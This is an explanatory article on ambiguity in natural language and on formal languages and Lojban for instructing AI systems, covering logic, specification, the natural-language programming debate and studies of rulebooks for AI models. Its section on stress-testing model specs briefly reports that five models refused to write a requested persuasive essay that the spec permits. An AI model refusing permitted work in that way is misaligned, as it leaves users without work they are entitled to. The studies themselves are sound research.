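# Unambiguous formal languages for instructing AI systems, and whether people can read and check them

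## Ambiguity, formal languages and specifications

A formal language is a notation whose rules determine which strings of symbols are well formed and what each one means, without relying on context. Logical formulas and computer programs are written in formal languages. In English and other natural languages, one sentence can have several meanings, and listeners use the situation to settle on one, often without noticing that they had a choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000), Gottfried Leibniz and Gottlob Frege both held, at least in part, that the vagueness and ambiguity of natural languages were reason enough to replace them with formal ones. Engineers have used formal languages for decades to state what a machine must do, and some researchers now want to use them to give goals and instructions to AI systems.

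### One instruction, two formulas

A hospital might give its ward software the rule "After every alarm, a nurse must be called." The rule has two readings, though few people would have trouble understanding it. It can mean that each alarm requires a call to some nurse, perhaps a different one each time, or that one particular nurse must be called after every alarm. First-order logic, the standard logic of "every", "some", "and", "not" and "if", has a separate formula for each reading.

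Any nurse: ∀x (Alarm(x) → ∃y (Nurse(y) & CalledAfter(y, x)))

Same nurse: ∃y (Nurse(y) & ∀x (Alarm(x) → CalledAfter(y, x)))

Here ∀x means "for every x", ∃y means "there is a y such that", the arrow means "if … then", and CalledAfter(y, x) is true when somebody calls y after x. Both formulas describe what has to happen on the ward for the rule to hold, and neither contains "must".

The two formulas contain the same symbols, but their different order changes the meaning. In the any-nurse formula, ∃y is inside the part that ∀x governs, so the choice of nurse may vary with the alarm. In the same-nurse formula, ∃y comes first, so one nurse has to serve for all alarms. In logic, the scope of a word like "every" or "some" is the part of the formula it governs, and a sentence that can be read in both ways has a scope ambiguity.

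The same-nurse formula is stronger than the any-nurse formula: if it is true and the ward has its one designated nurse, the any-nurse formula is also true. But if the software calls Anna after two alarms and Ben after a third, only the any-nurse formula is true. On a ward with a single nurse, the formulas are either both true or both false, so nobody could learn from watching that ward which rule the hospital meant.

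The standard philosophical example, "Every woman squeezed a man", has this pattern, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives both of its formulas. Some readings of this type are very hard to notice. "Someone is in a car accident every 10 seconds" could in principle mean that the same person has an accident every 10 seconds, but nobody takes it that way, because everyone knows enough about cars and drivers to rule it out.

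Linguists disagree about how to classify such cases. The encyclopedia classifies them as syntactic ambiguity, on the common assumption that one English sentence can correspond to several underlying logical forms, but adds that Pietroski and Hornstein doubt whether many of them are ambiguities. *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification* (Berry, Kamsties and Krieger, 2003), a handbook for people who write requirements and contracts, instead classifies "All linguists prefer a theory" as semantic ambiguity, a class for sentences with several readings but only one grammatical structure. The dispute makes little difference to someone formalizing the sentence, who has to choose between two formulas either way.

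### Four kinds of inexactness

A sentence is structurally ambiguous if people can parse it in more than one way and each parse has its own meaning. The alarm sentence is an example if parsing includes working out scope. A clearer example is the phrase "superfluous hair remover", which can mean a remover of superfluous hair or an unnecessary hair remover.

Lexical ambiguity occurs when a single word has more than one meaning. A "bat" can be an animal or a piece of sports equipment. The alarm sentence has a milder case, since "alarm" can mean the device on the wall or an occasion on which it sounds. Only the second meaning makes sense here. Readers discard the first so quickly that they may not notice doing so, but software that counts devices would not discard it.

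A vague word has borderline cases, which remain even when everyone agrees on which word is in use and how the sentence parses. Berry and colleagues give the example of a man 1.8 metres in height, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and no measurement or analysis would settle the question. In the alarm sentence, "after" is vague as people ordinarily take it. A call within ten seconds counts, and a call the following week does not, although it does come after the alarm. A call ten minutes later is a borderline case. A programmer can set a sharp limit by writing "within 60 seconds", but somebody has to choose that number because the meaning of "after" doesn't determine it.

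The fourth kind, underspecification, means leaving out a detail. Someone who says they are visiting "one of my sisters" has spoken clearly but hasn't said which sister. The alarm sentence leaves out who makes the call and whether they make it by pager, by telephone or by shouting.

Underspecification is easy to confuse with ambiguity. Berry and colleagues distinguish them by whether the listener has to work out which meaning the speaker intended. Someone who hears that Sue is visiting her cousin can follow the conversation without deciding whether the cousin is male or female, but someone who hears "We finally reached the bank" has to decide whether the speaker meant a river bank or a place that handles money. In cognitive linguistics, many authors use "vagueness" for what is here called underspecification.

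*Position* (Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend, 2026), a paper on what natural and formal languages are each good for, calls an omission indifferent when the speaker would accept any way of filling it, and pragmatic when the speaker has preferences that the listener is supposed to infer. The hospital may not care whether the nurse is called by pager or telephone, but it certainly wants a nurse who is on duty, and the sentence leaves that out. Pragmatic omissions also include preferences that people discover only when they see a result they dislike, as a ward manager might after a week of loudspeaker calls at three in the morning. In other pragmatic omissions, the speaker has no view of her own and trusts the listener to choose well, though not every choice would be acceptable.

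A translator into a formal language has to decide how to handle every omission, and the right choice depends on facts about the speaker that are not in the sentence. Context can also reverse the right choice. An order for filet mignon does not specify cooked or raw, but a customer in a restaurant expects it cooked, while a customer at the butcher's expects it raw.

People mostly fail to notice ambiguity. Berry and colleagues call it "unconscious disambiguation" when a reader takes the first meaning that comes to mind as the only one. A customer and a developer can therefore disagree about a requirement without either knowing it, as Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001) warned. One proposed test is to show a sentence to ten people and ask each what it means. Berry and colleagues accept this as a practical measure but point out that an eleventh person may find another reading.

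### What makes a language formal

Formal languages are built to avoid the first two kinds of inexactness. The designer lists the symbols and gives each one a single role, so none of them is lexically ambiguous. She then writes a grammar, which has a few rules for simple formulas and a few more for building longer formulas out of shorter ones. Only expressions formed by these rules count as formulas.

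Brackets prevent much of the ambiguity. The English sentence "John is married, and Mary is single, or Joe is crazy" has two parses, and so would a string such as A & B ∨ C (with ∨ for "or"). The grammar does not allow that string, but it allows ((A & B) ∨ C) and (A & (B ∨ C)), which are different formulas.

Every formula has only one parse, a theorem that logicians call unique readability. The proof starts with the first symbol of a compound formula, which identifies the rule applied last in building it. A formula that opens with ∀x must have come from the rule for "every", and one that opens with a negation sign from the rule for "not". An opening bracket means that a connective joins two shorter formulas. Because no formula is the beginning of a longer formula, the left-hand part can end in only one place, and the connective that follows is the main one. The same procedure then applies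 to each part. In the any-nurse formula, it finds "every" first, then "if … then", then "some" inside the "then" part, and no other parse is possible.

A sentence can have a single parse and still lack a meaning. *About Lojban*, an introduction to a constructed language with an unambiguous grammar, illustrates this with a nonsense sentence that begins "The clendits larthed a scoll". Any English speaker can identify the subject, verb and object, but nobody can tell whether the sentence is true. Similarly, a reader can parse a formula but can't tell whether it is true until someone supplies an interpretation.

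In first-order logic, an interpretation consists of a domain, which is the set of things the formulas are about, and an assignment of values to the basic symbols. The assignment gives each name one thing in the domain, each word like Nurse a set of those things, and each word like CalledAfter a set of ordered pairs of them. For example, the domain could be two alarms, a₁ and a₂, and two nurses, Anna and Ben, and CalledAfter could be assigned the pairs (Anna, a₁) and (Ben, a₂). Given an interpretation, fixed rules for "every", "some" and the other logical symbols determine whether each formula is true.

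The any-nurse formula has to hold for every x in the domain. When x is a₁, y can be Anna, and when x is a₂, y can be Ben. When x is a nurse, the "if" part is false, and logic counts a conditional with a false "if" part as true. (This convention leads to what engineers call vacuous satisfaction, where a system meets a rule because the rule's condition never arises.) So the any-nurse formula is true. The same-nurse formula is false because Anna fails as y when x is a₂ and Ben fails when x is a₁. Anyone who applies the rules correctly will get the same two answers.

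The truth of a formula with no free variables depends only on the domain and on the interpretation of its basic symbols, so no other context is needed. Vagueness can still enter through the interpretation. If the call went out after ten minutes, for example, the interpretation must either include the pair (Ben, a₂) in CalledAfter or leave it out. First-order logic allows no borderline membership, but it gives no help in deciding where to draw the line. Berry and colleagues remark that even formal descriptions are open to ambiguities, though to fewer of them. This is consistent with the unique readability theorem, which guarantees that a formula has only one structure but doesn't settle what its basic symbols mean. Two engineers can agree on every bracket in the any-nurse formula and still differ about what counts as an alarm.

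A formula with only one meaning can still leave a great deal unspecified. Wagner and colleagues define a formal language by deterministic rules for its syntax and semantics, and they allow one expression to stand for a whole set of objects. The any-nurse formula is unambiguous, but it doesn't specify which nurse to call, so it is true of many different nights on the ward. The program that places the call has to select a particular nurse.

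### Meeting the specification and meeting the need

A specification is a statement of what a system must do, separate from how it does so. The any-nurse formula could serve as one. Software could satisfy it by paging the nearest nurse or by ringing every nurse in the building after every alarm. For rules about behaviour over time, engineers often prefer temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually".

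Most specifications have not been formal. Berry and colleagues cite a University of Trento online survey in which 71.8% of the documents available for requirements analysis were in common natural language, 15.9% in structured natural language and 5.3% in formalized language. The figures are more than twenty years old, and they cover businesses that needed software, not makers of aircraft or chips.

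Engineers distinguish between verifying and validating a finished system. In NASA's systems engineering handbook, verification establishes that a product conforms to its specification, and validation establishes that it does what the customer intended in the environment where the customer will use it. Barry Boehm's 1984 version, repeated in course slides at UC Irvine, has a developer ask "Am I building the product right?" and then "Am I building the right product?" Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011) extend validation to checking whether the requirements properly represent what the customer needs. This sense of validation matters most for formal languages. Here, verification means checking a system or a proof against a given specification, and validation means checking that the specification is what people want.

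Suppose the hospital wants the charge nurse to hear about every alarm, so that one person knows about all of them. An analyst understands the request in the other sense and writes the any-nurse formula. A programmer builds software that rotates the calls among the staff, and an engineer proves that the software calls some nurse after every alarm. A proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs, may confirm every step of her proof. The system passes verification but is still not the one the hospital wanted. Further work on the proof would not reveal the mistake, because the proof only shows that the software satisfies the formula.

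This can also happen when the analyst leaves out a condition. Software that holds all of a night's alarms and calls a nurse at seven in the morning satisfies the any-nurse formula, and so does software that calls a nurse who is at home asleep. The analyst could have added a time limit and a condition about who is on duty, if she had thought of them.

Berry and colleagues describe an ambiguity in a real requirement, taken from the work of Parnas, Asmis and Madey. The requirement was to shut off some pumps if the water level "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". Because the water level varied continuously, this could refer to the mean, median, root mean square or minimum level over the four seconds. The grammar does not cause this ambiguity. The engineers assumed the minimum without noticing that they had made an assumption.

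The minimum reading is dangerous when the tank has large, fast waves. If the level swings between 99 and 105 metres every two seconds, its average is around 102, but it never stays above 100 for four seconds, so the pumps keep running. A program built to the minimum reading would still pass every test based on that reading. Berry and colleagues admit that they too saw only this reading at first, because nobody had told them about the waves. In still water, all four readings give the same result. A formula would have forced the engineers to write down "minimum", and someone who knew the tank might then have objected, but only if that person read and understood the formula.

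### Priors and bits

The engineers read the text expecting water in a tank to be roughly flat. In probability theory, such expectations are described by a prior, the set of probabilities that someone assigns to the possible meanings or outcomes before hearing a message. The message then changes those probabilities, and information theory measures in bits how much it has to convey. If the receiver gave an outcome probability p, identifying that outcome takes log₂(1/p) bits.

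Suppose a ward has eight nurses and the receiver thinks each is equally likely to be the one on call. Each has probability 1/8, and log₂ 8 is 3, so naming the right one takes 3 bits. This is equivalent to asking three yes-or-no questions that each halve the candidates, from eight to four to two to one. A message takes fewer bits the more the receiver expects it, so if the receiver already gives Anna a probability of 1/2, naming her takes only 1 bit. Naming any of the other seven, at 1/14 each, then takes about 3.8 bits.

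The same arithmetic applies to readings of a sentence. If a programmer gives the any-nurse reading a probability of 0.9, a hospital that intends that reading needs to supply only about 0.15 bits, while one that intends the same-nurse reading has to supply about 3.3 bits and may not know that the programmer needs them.

A message also needs to carry less information when its sender would accept any of several outputs. Wagner and colleagues measure how specific a task is by how far it narrows the possible outputs. When all outputs are equally likely, the measure is the logarithm of the number of possible outputs minus the logarithm of the number of acceptable ones. A task has a specificity of 3 bits if only one of the eight nurses is acceptable, 2 bits if two are, and 0 bits if all eight are.

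Instructing a machine in a formal language raises two questions. The first is how much of a text's meaning the notation determines, and how much depends on what the writer and receiver already share. The second is whether people can understand a formal text well enough to notice when it is not what they meant.

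## The argument over replacing ordinary language

Programmers have hoped to write programs in English for about as long as programming languages have existed. *On Program Synthesis and Large Language Models*, a column in *Communications of the ACM*, recounts that Jean Sammet proposed English as the programming language of the future in 1966, and that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called it the hottest new one in 2023. In June 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that the new programming language was "human". The arguments against programming in ordinary language are largely the ones people now make for instructing AI systems in formal languages.

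### Dijkstra's case for symbols

The best-known reply is a short essay by the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1979), *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*. Dijkstra thought some of his contemporaries had misidentified what made programming hard. They blamed the fact that machines required a formal notation and then carried out obviously mistaken instructions to the letter. They wanted machines that would accept instructions in the user's own language and do more of the work themselves.

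Dijkstra argues that moving work from the human to the machine doesn't necessarily reduce the human's work, because the total isn't fixed. Communicating across an interface takes work too, and changing the interface can increase the work on both sides. He offers no measurements for this, only what he calls sobering experience. His point is sound, but it leaves open whether a particular change would reduce the human's work.

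Dijkstra argues that people can manipulate formal texts by following a few simple rules. Anyone can get from 3x + 5 = 20 to 3x = 15 and then to x = 5 without knowing what x stands for. The rules also exclude a great deal of nonsense. Suppose a ward's log shows that somebody called a nurse after every alarm. A tired reader might conclude that the same nurse was called every time, and in English the step hardly sounds wrong. In first-order logic, it would mean changing ∀x∃y (for every alarm, there is a nurse) to ∃y∀x (there is one nurse for all the alarms), and no rule allows that step. Dijkstra says that the "naturalness" of our native languages comes down to the ease of making statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

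The protection has limits, and he concedes some of them. High-level programming languages turn many silly mistakes into error messages, but a machine will still execute well-formed nonsense. Many other mistakes make sense as instructions, such as the formula that allowed any nurse to be called when the hospital wanted its charge nurse.

### The evidence from mathematics

Dijkstra's main evidence is historical. He writes that Greek mathematics got stuck because it stayed verbal and pictorial, and that algebra in the Islamic world died when it went back to words after a timid attempt at symbols. In his account, the modern world could emerge only when Western Europe adopted the notations designed by Viète, Descartes, Leibniz and later Boole.

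Part of Dijkstra's argument holds up well. He says that symbols let schoolchildren do what once took genius, and the history of algebra supports him. In the ninth century al-Khwarizmi wrote his equations in words and treated quadratic equations as several separate cases. In 1545 Girolamo Cardano worked through more than a dozen kinds of cubic equation one at a time. Today a single formula covers every quadratic, and teenagers learn it at school.

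The dates fit his story less well. Cardano published his solution of the cubic in 1545, and Viète introduced letters for the known quantities of an equation only in 1591, so algebra made a major advance before it had the notation that supposedly made such advances possible. Al-Khwarizmi's algebra was also written in words from the start, so it had no symbols to abandon. Merging all those cases into one formula required mathematicians to accept negative numbers as well as new notation, and we can't tell from the history how much each contributed. Most importantly, mathematicians used symbols to calculate, among colleagues who already agreed on what they were calculating. Their success is good evidence that symbols help people reason, but much weaker evidence that symbols are the best way to tell someone what you want.

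Dijkstra ends by guessing that machines programmable in native languages would be as difficult to make as to use. Companies have now made them, so the difficulty of making them looks like a poor reason not to try. The blog post *dijkstra coding agents and natural language programming* defends a narrower version of his view. It grants that coding agents (AI systems that write and repair software) are good at building programs from English requests and test results. But it argues that they usually don't produce programs in Dijkstra's stronger sense, which are designed so that people can understand and justify them by disciplined reasoning.

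*On Program Synthesis and Large Language Models* tries to settle the matter with complexity theory. Program synthesis means finding a program that satisfies a given specification. Even for some simple specification languages, this belongs to a class of problems whose running time most researchers expect to grow exponentially, on the order of 2ⁿ steps for a specification of size n. At n = 50, that is about a million billion steps. Apart from their syntax, formal specification languages are parts of English, so synthesis from English can be no easier. The argument is correct but proves less than intended. It applies to methods that must succeed on every specification, which human programmers don't manage either. It also applies equally to formal specifications, so it gives no reason to prefer one kind of language to the other. For that, the column relies on the familiar complaint that English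 is ambiguous.

### A threshold instead of a preference

Wagner and colleagues, in a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argue that each kind of language suits some tasks and that one can say roughly where the boundary lies. They arrange descriptions on a "ladder of specification". Indifferent omissions are at the top, with pragmatic omissions just below. Next comes full specification, which states every relevant detail, as program code does, or the exact red, green and blue values of a colour. At the bottom is overspecification, which repeats information, as in "a cat, not a dog". This takes more words but protects against misunderstanding.

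Their theorem compares two ways of getting a result by the number of bits each requires. In the first, the user describes a task in ordinary language and a machine produces something that fits the description. In the second, the user writes the result directly in a formal language.

How much information ordinary language has to convey depends on the task's specificity, s. Wagner and colleagues define specificity as the least information the machine's output can carry about the output the user has in mind while still being acceptable almost every time. If only the exact output is acceptable, specificity equals the entropy of the intended output, which is the average number of bits needed to identify it among all possible outputs.

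Ordinary language also has an overhead, which they call the translation gap. An efficient code gives common things short descriptions, but what is common in one domain may be rare in speech. Their example is the colour of bananas. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the bananas in a set of pictures are yellow, a quarter green and a quarter brown. The best code uses 1 bit for yellow and 2 for each of the others, an average of 1.5. But people seldom write "yellow banana", because readers assume it, so a code fitted to written English might use 1 bit for brown and 2 each for yellow and green. On these pictures that code averages 1.75 bits, and the extra 0.25 is the gap. (It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions.) A language used for many subjects will always have such gaps, and the more the subjects differ, the larger the average gap must be.

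In the proof, the user turns the output she has in mind into a task, and the task into a description, from which the machine generates an output. No step can add information about what she had in mind, so her description must carry at least s bits. Expressing those bits in ordinary language adds the gap. A formal text describes the output completely, even when the task requires only part of that description. It therefore needs the full entropy plus the formal language's redundancy, which is the number of bits it uses beyond the minimum.

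Suppose an output has 100 bits of entropy, the formal redundancy is 20 bits, and the translation gap is 30 bits. The formal text then needs 120 bits, and ordinary language needs at least s + 30 bits. That minimum equals 120 bits when s = 90.

| Specificity of the task (bits) | Ordinary language, at least | Formal text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 120 |
| 60 | 90 | 120 |
| 90 | 120 | 120 |
| 100 | 130 | 120 |

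For tasks below 90 bits, ordinary language can be shorter, but it need not be, because s + 30 is only its minimum length. From 90 bits upwards, it cannot be shorter. The crossover also depends on how compact the formal language is. If the formal language had 35 bits of redundancy, the crossover would be at 105 bits, beyond the most demanding task possible, and the theorem would give no reason to switch.

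The minimum looks too high for easy tasks. When s = 0, any output will do, so the user could say nothing, yet the formula still requires 30 bits. If the gap instead grew in proportion to what the user had to convey, reaching 30 bits only at s = 100, ordinary language would need at least 1.3 × s bits and the crossover would move to about 92. There would still be a threshold, but its exact position is unreliable.

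Wagner and colleagues also use length as the measure of effort throughout. They acknowledge that formal languages take effort to learn, which would raise the threshold, and that people often need several attempts to write a prompt, which would lower it. The theorem also leaves out the consequences of a misunderstanding.

The theorem assumes that the formal language is the output format itself, so the alternative to asking for a picture is to supply its pixels, and the alternative to asking for a program is to write the code. Choosing between an English rule and a formula is different. The any-nurse formula is formal but true of many different nights on the ward, so it doesn't have to describe one night completely. And a person who asks an AI system to run a hospital well has no finished output in mind and no file format to put it in. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether goals or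 values belong in formulas.

The argument does fit what happens when people ask for pictures. A colour image of 250 by 250 pixels can take 2^1,500,000 forms, and specifying one of them in a 32-character alphabet would take 300,000 characters, about as many as a novel. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that most of those images are noise nobody would ask for, so the figure illustrates a limit rather than the length of a typical prompt. They also cite more useful evidence, a 2023 dataset of sessions with the image generator Midjourney, in which prompts grew longer and more complex as users kept trying. Users also drifted towards terms such as "4k" and "artstation", which improve the pictures regardless of their ordinary meaning. People evidently had to state things they had expected the program to infer. But the longer prompts don't show that prompting took more time than drawing or editing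 the picture by hand, because the dataset would have to be compared with how long those users needed to do that.

The pattern is similar in other media. "Relaxing piano music" is an efficient request, but a particular melody is easier to write down as notes. Little can go wrong with a request for a bar chart of sales data, whereas production software has to meet requirements for security and unusual inputs that emerge only in testing. But for prose, a few bullet points may take less work than writing the full text if the writer doesn't mind how the sentences turn out.

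Wagner and colleagues argue that better models will not make formal languages obsolete, because the gap comes from the languages and would remain even with a perfect model. They also respond to programmers who think code generators do more harm than good, arguing that leaving things out is often efficient. (In a 2025 Stack Overflow survey that they cite, 84% of respondents reported using AI tools, but 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy and only 33% trusted it.) They recommend mixing ordinary and formal language, for instance by describing a portrait's style in words and sketching its layout.

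### Two defences of plain English

In August 2025, Don Syme, a researcher at GitHub Next, directly challenged Dijkstra in *On Natural Language Programming* (Syme, 2025). He argued that well-written natural language is now good enough to guide computers repeatedly through tasks that matter to people, and asked whether clarity should replace symbols as the standard. A week later, in *What Kind of Programming is Natural Language Programming?* (Syme, 2025), he compared the practice to constraint programming, in which a programmer states conditions and the computer looks for any solution that meets them. On this view, much of what critics call ambiguity is useful generality, and programming well often means specifying less.

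This is right about omissions that don't matter, such as whether to use a pager or a telephone, but not about the alarm sentence, because the hospital means only one of its two readings. The comparison also partly works against Syme, because a constraint program is a formal text with a definite set of solutions, while the solutions to an English request depend on who reads it.

In *On the success of 'natural language programming'* (2025), Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, accepts that natural language is ambiguous. He traces a common bug in implementations of Paxos, a method for getting networked computers to agree, to an ambiguity in its inventor's own prose description. He also accepts that symbolic reasoning is powerful, but argues that people have always specified almost all programs in natural language. Customers say roughly what they want, and developers fill the gaps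 with common sense or ask questions, such as whether a "daily average" is a mean or a median. He describes specification as a loop that builds up shared context, so that later requests can be short.

Dijkstra was writing about the interface between programmer and machine, while Brooker starts from the conversation between customer and programmer, which people have mostly held in ordinary language. Language models can now take part in that conversation and write the code as well. In the crossover theorem, extra rounds of prompting are a burden on the user. Brooker sees them as the way a vague wish becomes a specification, and thinks critics are wrong to treat them as failures.

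The loop only fixes mistakes that somebody notices. Brooker recognises that it may not be obvious that the current answer is wrong and the program needs another round. The pump engineers who took "remains above 100 meters" to mean the minimum level would have had no reason to ask what it meant. Where exact answers matter, Brooker would go back to symbols, such as program code or the specification language TLA+, or have software restate a policy so that the customer can check it. In practice this is close to what Wagner and colleagues recommend, and the disagreement is mostly about which language people should start from.

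### Rulebooks for AI systems

AI companies start from English even for rules that govern everything their models do, such as those published in OpenAI's model spec and Anthropic's constitution. Developers use such documents in training, partly by having language models judge responses against the rules. If a rule is unclear, training can reward one behaviour in one case and the opposite in the next.

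Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for requests that model specs handle badly. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one, the user asks for a paragraph assuring a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. Adding versions in which the user strongly favours one of the values brought the total to more than 410,000 scenarios. Twelve models from four companies answered, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how far it favoured each value. In a more varied subset of 300,000 scenarios, over 70,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

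Companies may want different behaviour, so disagreement between their models proves little about whether the rules are unclear. A more informative comparison used only five OpenAI models, all trained to follow the same published spec. Three judge models from different companies read the whole spec and decided by majority whether each response complied. In randomly chosen scenarios, all five responses failed or left the judges unsure 1.1% of the time. The figure was 5.1% in scenarios where the five models disagreed strongly. It was 0.7% at the lowest level of disagreement and 9.7% at the highest.

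The judges often disagreed too. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of 5,000 responses, and their overall agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was only 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If one judge's objection is enough to fail a response, that 9.7% becomes 49.4%. For example, the judges split over a science curriculum written for a parent who wanted to omit evolution and climate change. One passed it because it found nothing false in it, while another ruled that the omissions broke the requirement of factual accuracy. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attribute most of them to different interpretations, not to errors.

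A formal grammar settles how a sentence parses, but the unclear rules that Zhang and colleagues analyse are all unclear for other reasons. Some rules conflict, so a model told to assume the best intentions and also to avoid harm may be unable to do both. Translating them into logic wouldn't remove the conflict, though it might expose it sooner. Other rules are vague, like the demand for an "objective point of view", and somebody would still have to decide where objectivity ends. In at least one case, the models may have failed to learn a rule that was clear enough. All five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the spec explicitly allows requests for any point of view. Zhang and colleagues see a tension between the spec's principles there.

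Courts have long experience with rules like these, and He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) borrowed two of their remedies in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. They turned 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution into separate rules and had five openly available models judge whether responses in 1,000 real conversations complied with each. For 20 of the rules, the models were not unanimous in more than half of the conversations. For the requirement to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they were not unanimous in over 85%. Unanimity is a strict test, so the researchers also measured the entropy of the verdicts, which is 0 when all the models agree. With yes-or-no verdicts, the entropy is 0.72 bits for a four-to-one split and 0.97 bits for a three-to-two split.

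He and colleagues tried to reduce the disagreement by telling the judges how to interpret the rules. They adapted twelve strategies from legal practice, including a narrow one that keeps to the text and a broad one that follows its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, judges given no strategy disagreed the most or nearly the most. How much each strategy helped depended on the rule, and only a few of the twelve reduced disagreement over "humanity's benefit".

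The other remedy was to rewrite the rules. A language model proposed new wordings for five rules, and He and colleagues favoured those that produced the least disagreement. When "Minimize overall threats to humanity" became "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", the rule's average entropy on 5,000 new conversations fell from 0.413 to 0.033 bits, though the new wording is hardly less vague. The judges in this experiment were a single model prompted with the twelve strategies, so the result shows only that one model's judgments became more consistent across those strategies.

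Another revision made a rule more consistent by reducing what it required. The original required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The new version only forbids it to "promote or condone" them, and the entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. A soup recipe satisfies the new rule but, on a strict reading, breaks the old one because it does nothing to oppose torture. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. More consistent judgments don't guarantee that a rule still matches what its author intended, as He and colleagues themselves warn.

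## Logical languages that people could speak

The rewritten rules that He and colleagues tested were still in ordinary English. A more radical idea is for people to talk to each other and to machines in a new everyday language whose grammar allows only one parse of each sentence.

In the seventeenth century Leibniz hoped for a "universal characteristic", a notation with a symbol for every basic concept, in which people could settle disputes by calculating, but he never completed it. In 1955 the American sociologist James Cooke Brown began work on Loglan, a speakable language built on predicate logic, and presented it in *Scientific American* in 1960. He wanted to test the Sapir–Whorf hypothesis, which holds that the structure of a language constrains how its speakers think. *About Lojban* recounts that Brown later claimed copyright over parts of the language and restricted what its users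 could do with it. Some of those users formed the Logical Language Group and, from 1987, built a separate version called Lojban.

### Numbered places and spoken brackets

A simple Lojban sentence has a relation word and words for the things it relates. Each relation word has numbered places, and its definition fixes what goes in each. The Logical Language Group's *Frequently Asked Questions About Lojban* gives the example of *dunda*, which means "x1 gives x2 to x3". In *mi pu dunda le cukta le ninmu*, "I" fills the first place, "the book" the second and "the woman" the third, while *pu* marks the past. The sentence means "I gave the book to the woman", and the definition of *dunda* rules out the reading "I gave the woman to the book".

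Lojban speakers also pronounce their punctuation. The word *ke* opens a bracket and *ke'e* closes it. The usual example is the English phrase "pretty little girls' school", which Lojban speakers translate using *melbi* (pretty), *cmalu* (little), *nixli* (girl) and *ckule* (school). Four words in a fixed order can be bracketed in five ways, and each has its own form in Lojban.

| Lojban | Grouping | Rough meaning |
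|---|---|---|
| *melbi cmalu nixli ckule* | ((pretty little) girl) school | a school for girls who are small in a pretty way |
| *melbi cmalu ke nixli ckule ke'e* | (pretty little) (girl school) | a girls' school that is small in a pretty way |
| *melbi ke cmalu nixli ke'e ckule* | (pretty (little girl)) school | a school for pretty little girls |
| *melbi ke cmalu nixli ckule ke'e* | pretty ((little girl) school) | a pretty school for little girls |
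| *melbi ke cmalu ke nixli ckule ke'e ke'e* | pretty (little (girl school)) | a small girls' school that is pretty |

John Cowan's reference grammar, *The Complete Lojban Language* (1997), gives forty versions. Each of the five groupings has three joins, and at each join the speaker can either let one part modify the other or link them with *je* ("and"), which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 variants per grouping. Many versions are absurd, including those that describe something as both a girl and a school.

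Without brackets, Lojban words group from the left, which produces the meaning in the first row. Someone who copies the English word order therefore says something unambiguous that she almost certainly didn't mean, and a parser would accept it.

Scope works similarly, because quantifiers take scope in the order people say them. A speaker can put them at the front of the sentence, where *ro da su'o de zo'u* means "for every x there is a y such that" and *su'o de ro da zo'u* means "there is a y such that for every x". These are pronounceable versions of the openings of the two formulas for the alarm sentence.

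### What the grammar leaves open

The meanings in the table are based on reading "girl school" as a school for girls, but *nixli ckule* doesn't specify that. In a Lojban compound, the first word modifies the second in some way that the listener has to work out. *Ckule* has five places, for the school, its location, its subject, its students and whoever runs it, and girls could plausibly belong in any of the last three. A speaker can specify which one by saying *ckule be fi lo nixli* for a school that teaches about girls, *ckule be fo lo nixli* for one with girls as students, or *ckule be fu lo nixli* for one run by girls. But she has to notice that the short form is unclear, and a speaker who has only ever thought of schools for girls may not.

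Speakers can also leave places empty. *Mi dunda* is a complete sentence meaning "I give something to someone", and the listener infers the rest from context. Tense and number are optional too. The Logical Language Group argues that this is safer than vagueness in English because listeners can tell exactly what is missing. It says a hearer may not know what you meant but "will always understand what you said".

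That is true of the places a word has, but many problems with instructions involve something else. The definition of *dunda* shows that the sentence omits a recipient, but no definition would show that the hospital forgot to require a nurse who is on duty. An empty place also looks the same whether the speaker doesn't care what fills it or expects the listener to know.

So Lojban fully removes only structural ambiguity, one of the four kinds of inexactness. It removes much lexical ambiguity, since its designers allowed no homonyms and no root words with several unrelated meanings, but each compound still has more than one possible meaning. Vagueness remains, because no grammar can determine how small a school must be to count as *cmalu*. Underspecification also remains, though some of it is easier to see.

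Lojban guarantees a unique parse, which shows which words belong together, but turning that parse into logic requires further rules, and the community has revised some of them. In 2003 the Logical Language Group approved a reform called *xorlo*, which changed how articles and quantifiers work, so an older text can parse as before but have a different logical meaning. The front page of the group's wiki, *Lojban*, also lists a volunteer project announced in 2023 to define a formal semantics for the language. Lojban therefore has a formal grammar but is not yet a fully formal language.

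### Lojban as a language for machines

Lojban appealed to AI researchers because computers once had serious trouble parsing English. In *Meeting the Computer Halfway* (2004), Speer and Havasi proposed that the user learn Lojban and the computer translate it into logic. They thought this would be easier than having the computer handle English or the user learn the system's internal code.

Their program, JIMPE, ran each sentence through a parser to get its single parse tree. It then reduced sentences that differed only in word order to the same representation, broke them into logical expressions and stored these in a database. In one exchange, the user told it that if Bob was green then Eric was blue, and then that Eric was not blue. JIMPE concluded that Bob was not green. It needed no dictionary for this, because Lojban's rules show which words are names and which are relations.

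Without a dictionary, JIMPE also had no information about what "blue" meant, so someone would have had to tell it that a blue thing isn't red. Its rules covered about a quarter of the reference grammar, so it could handle roughly as much Lojban as a beginner. Speer and Havasi also attached probabilities to its logical expressions, partly because they expected Lojban speakers to be vague. Although the parser removed the guesswork about structure, the program still had to guess at meaning, such as whether "a dog" and a later mention of "the dog" referred to the same animal.

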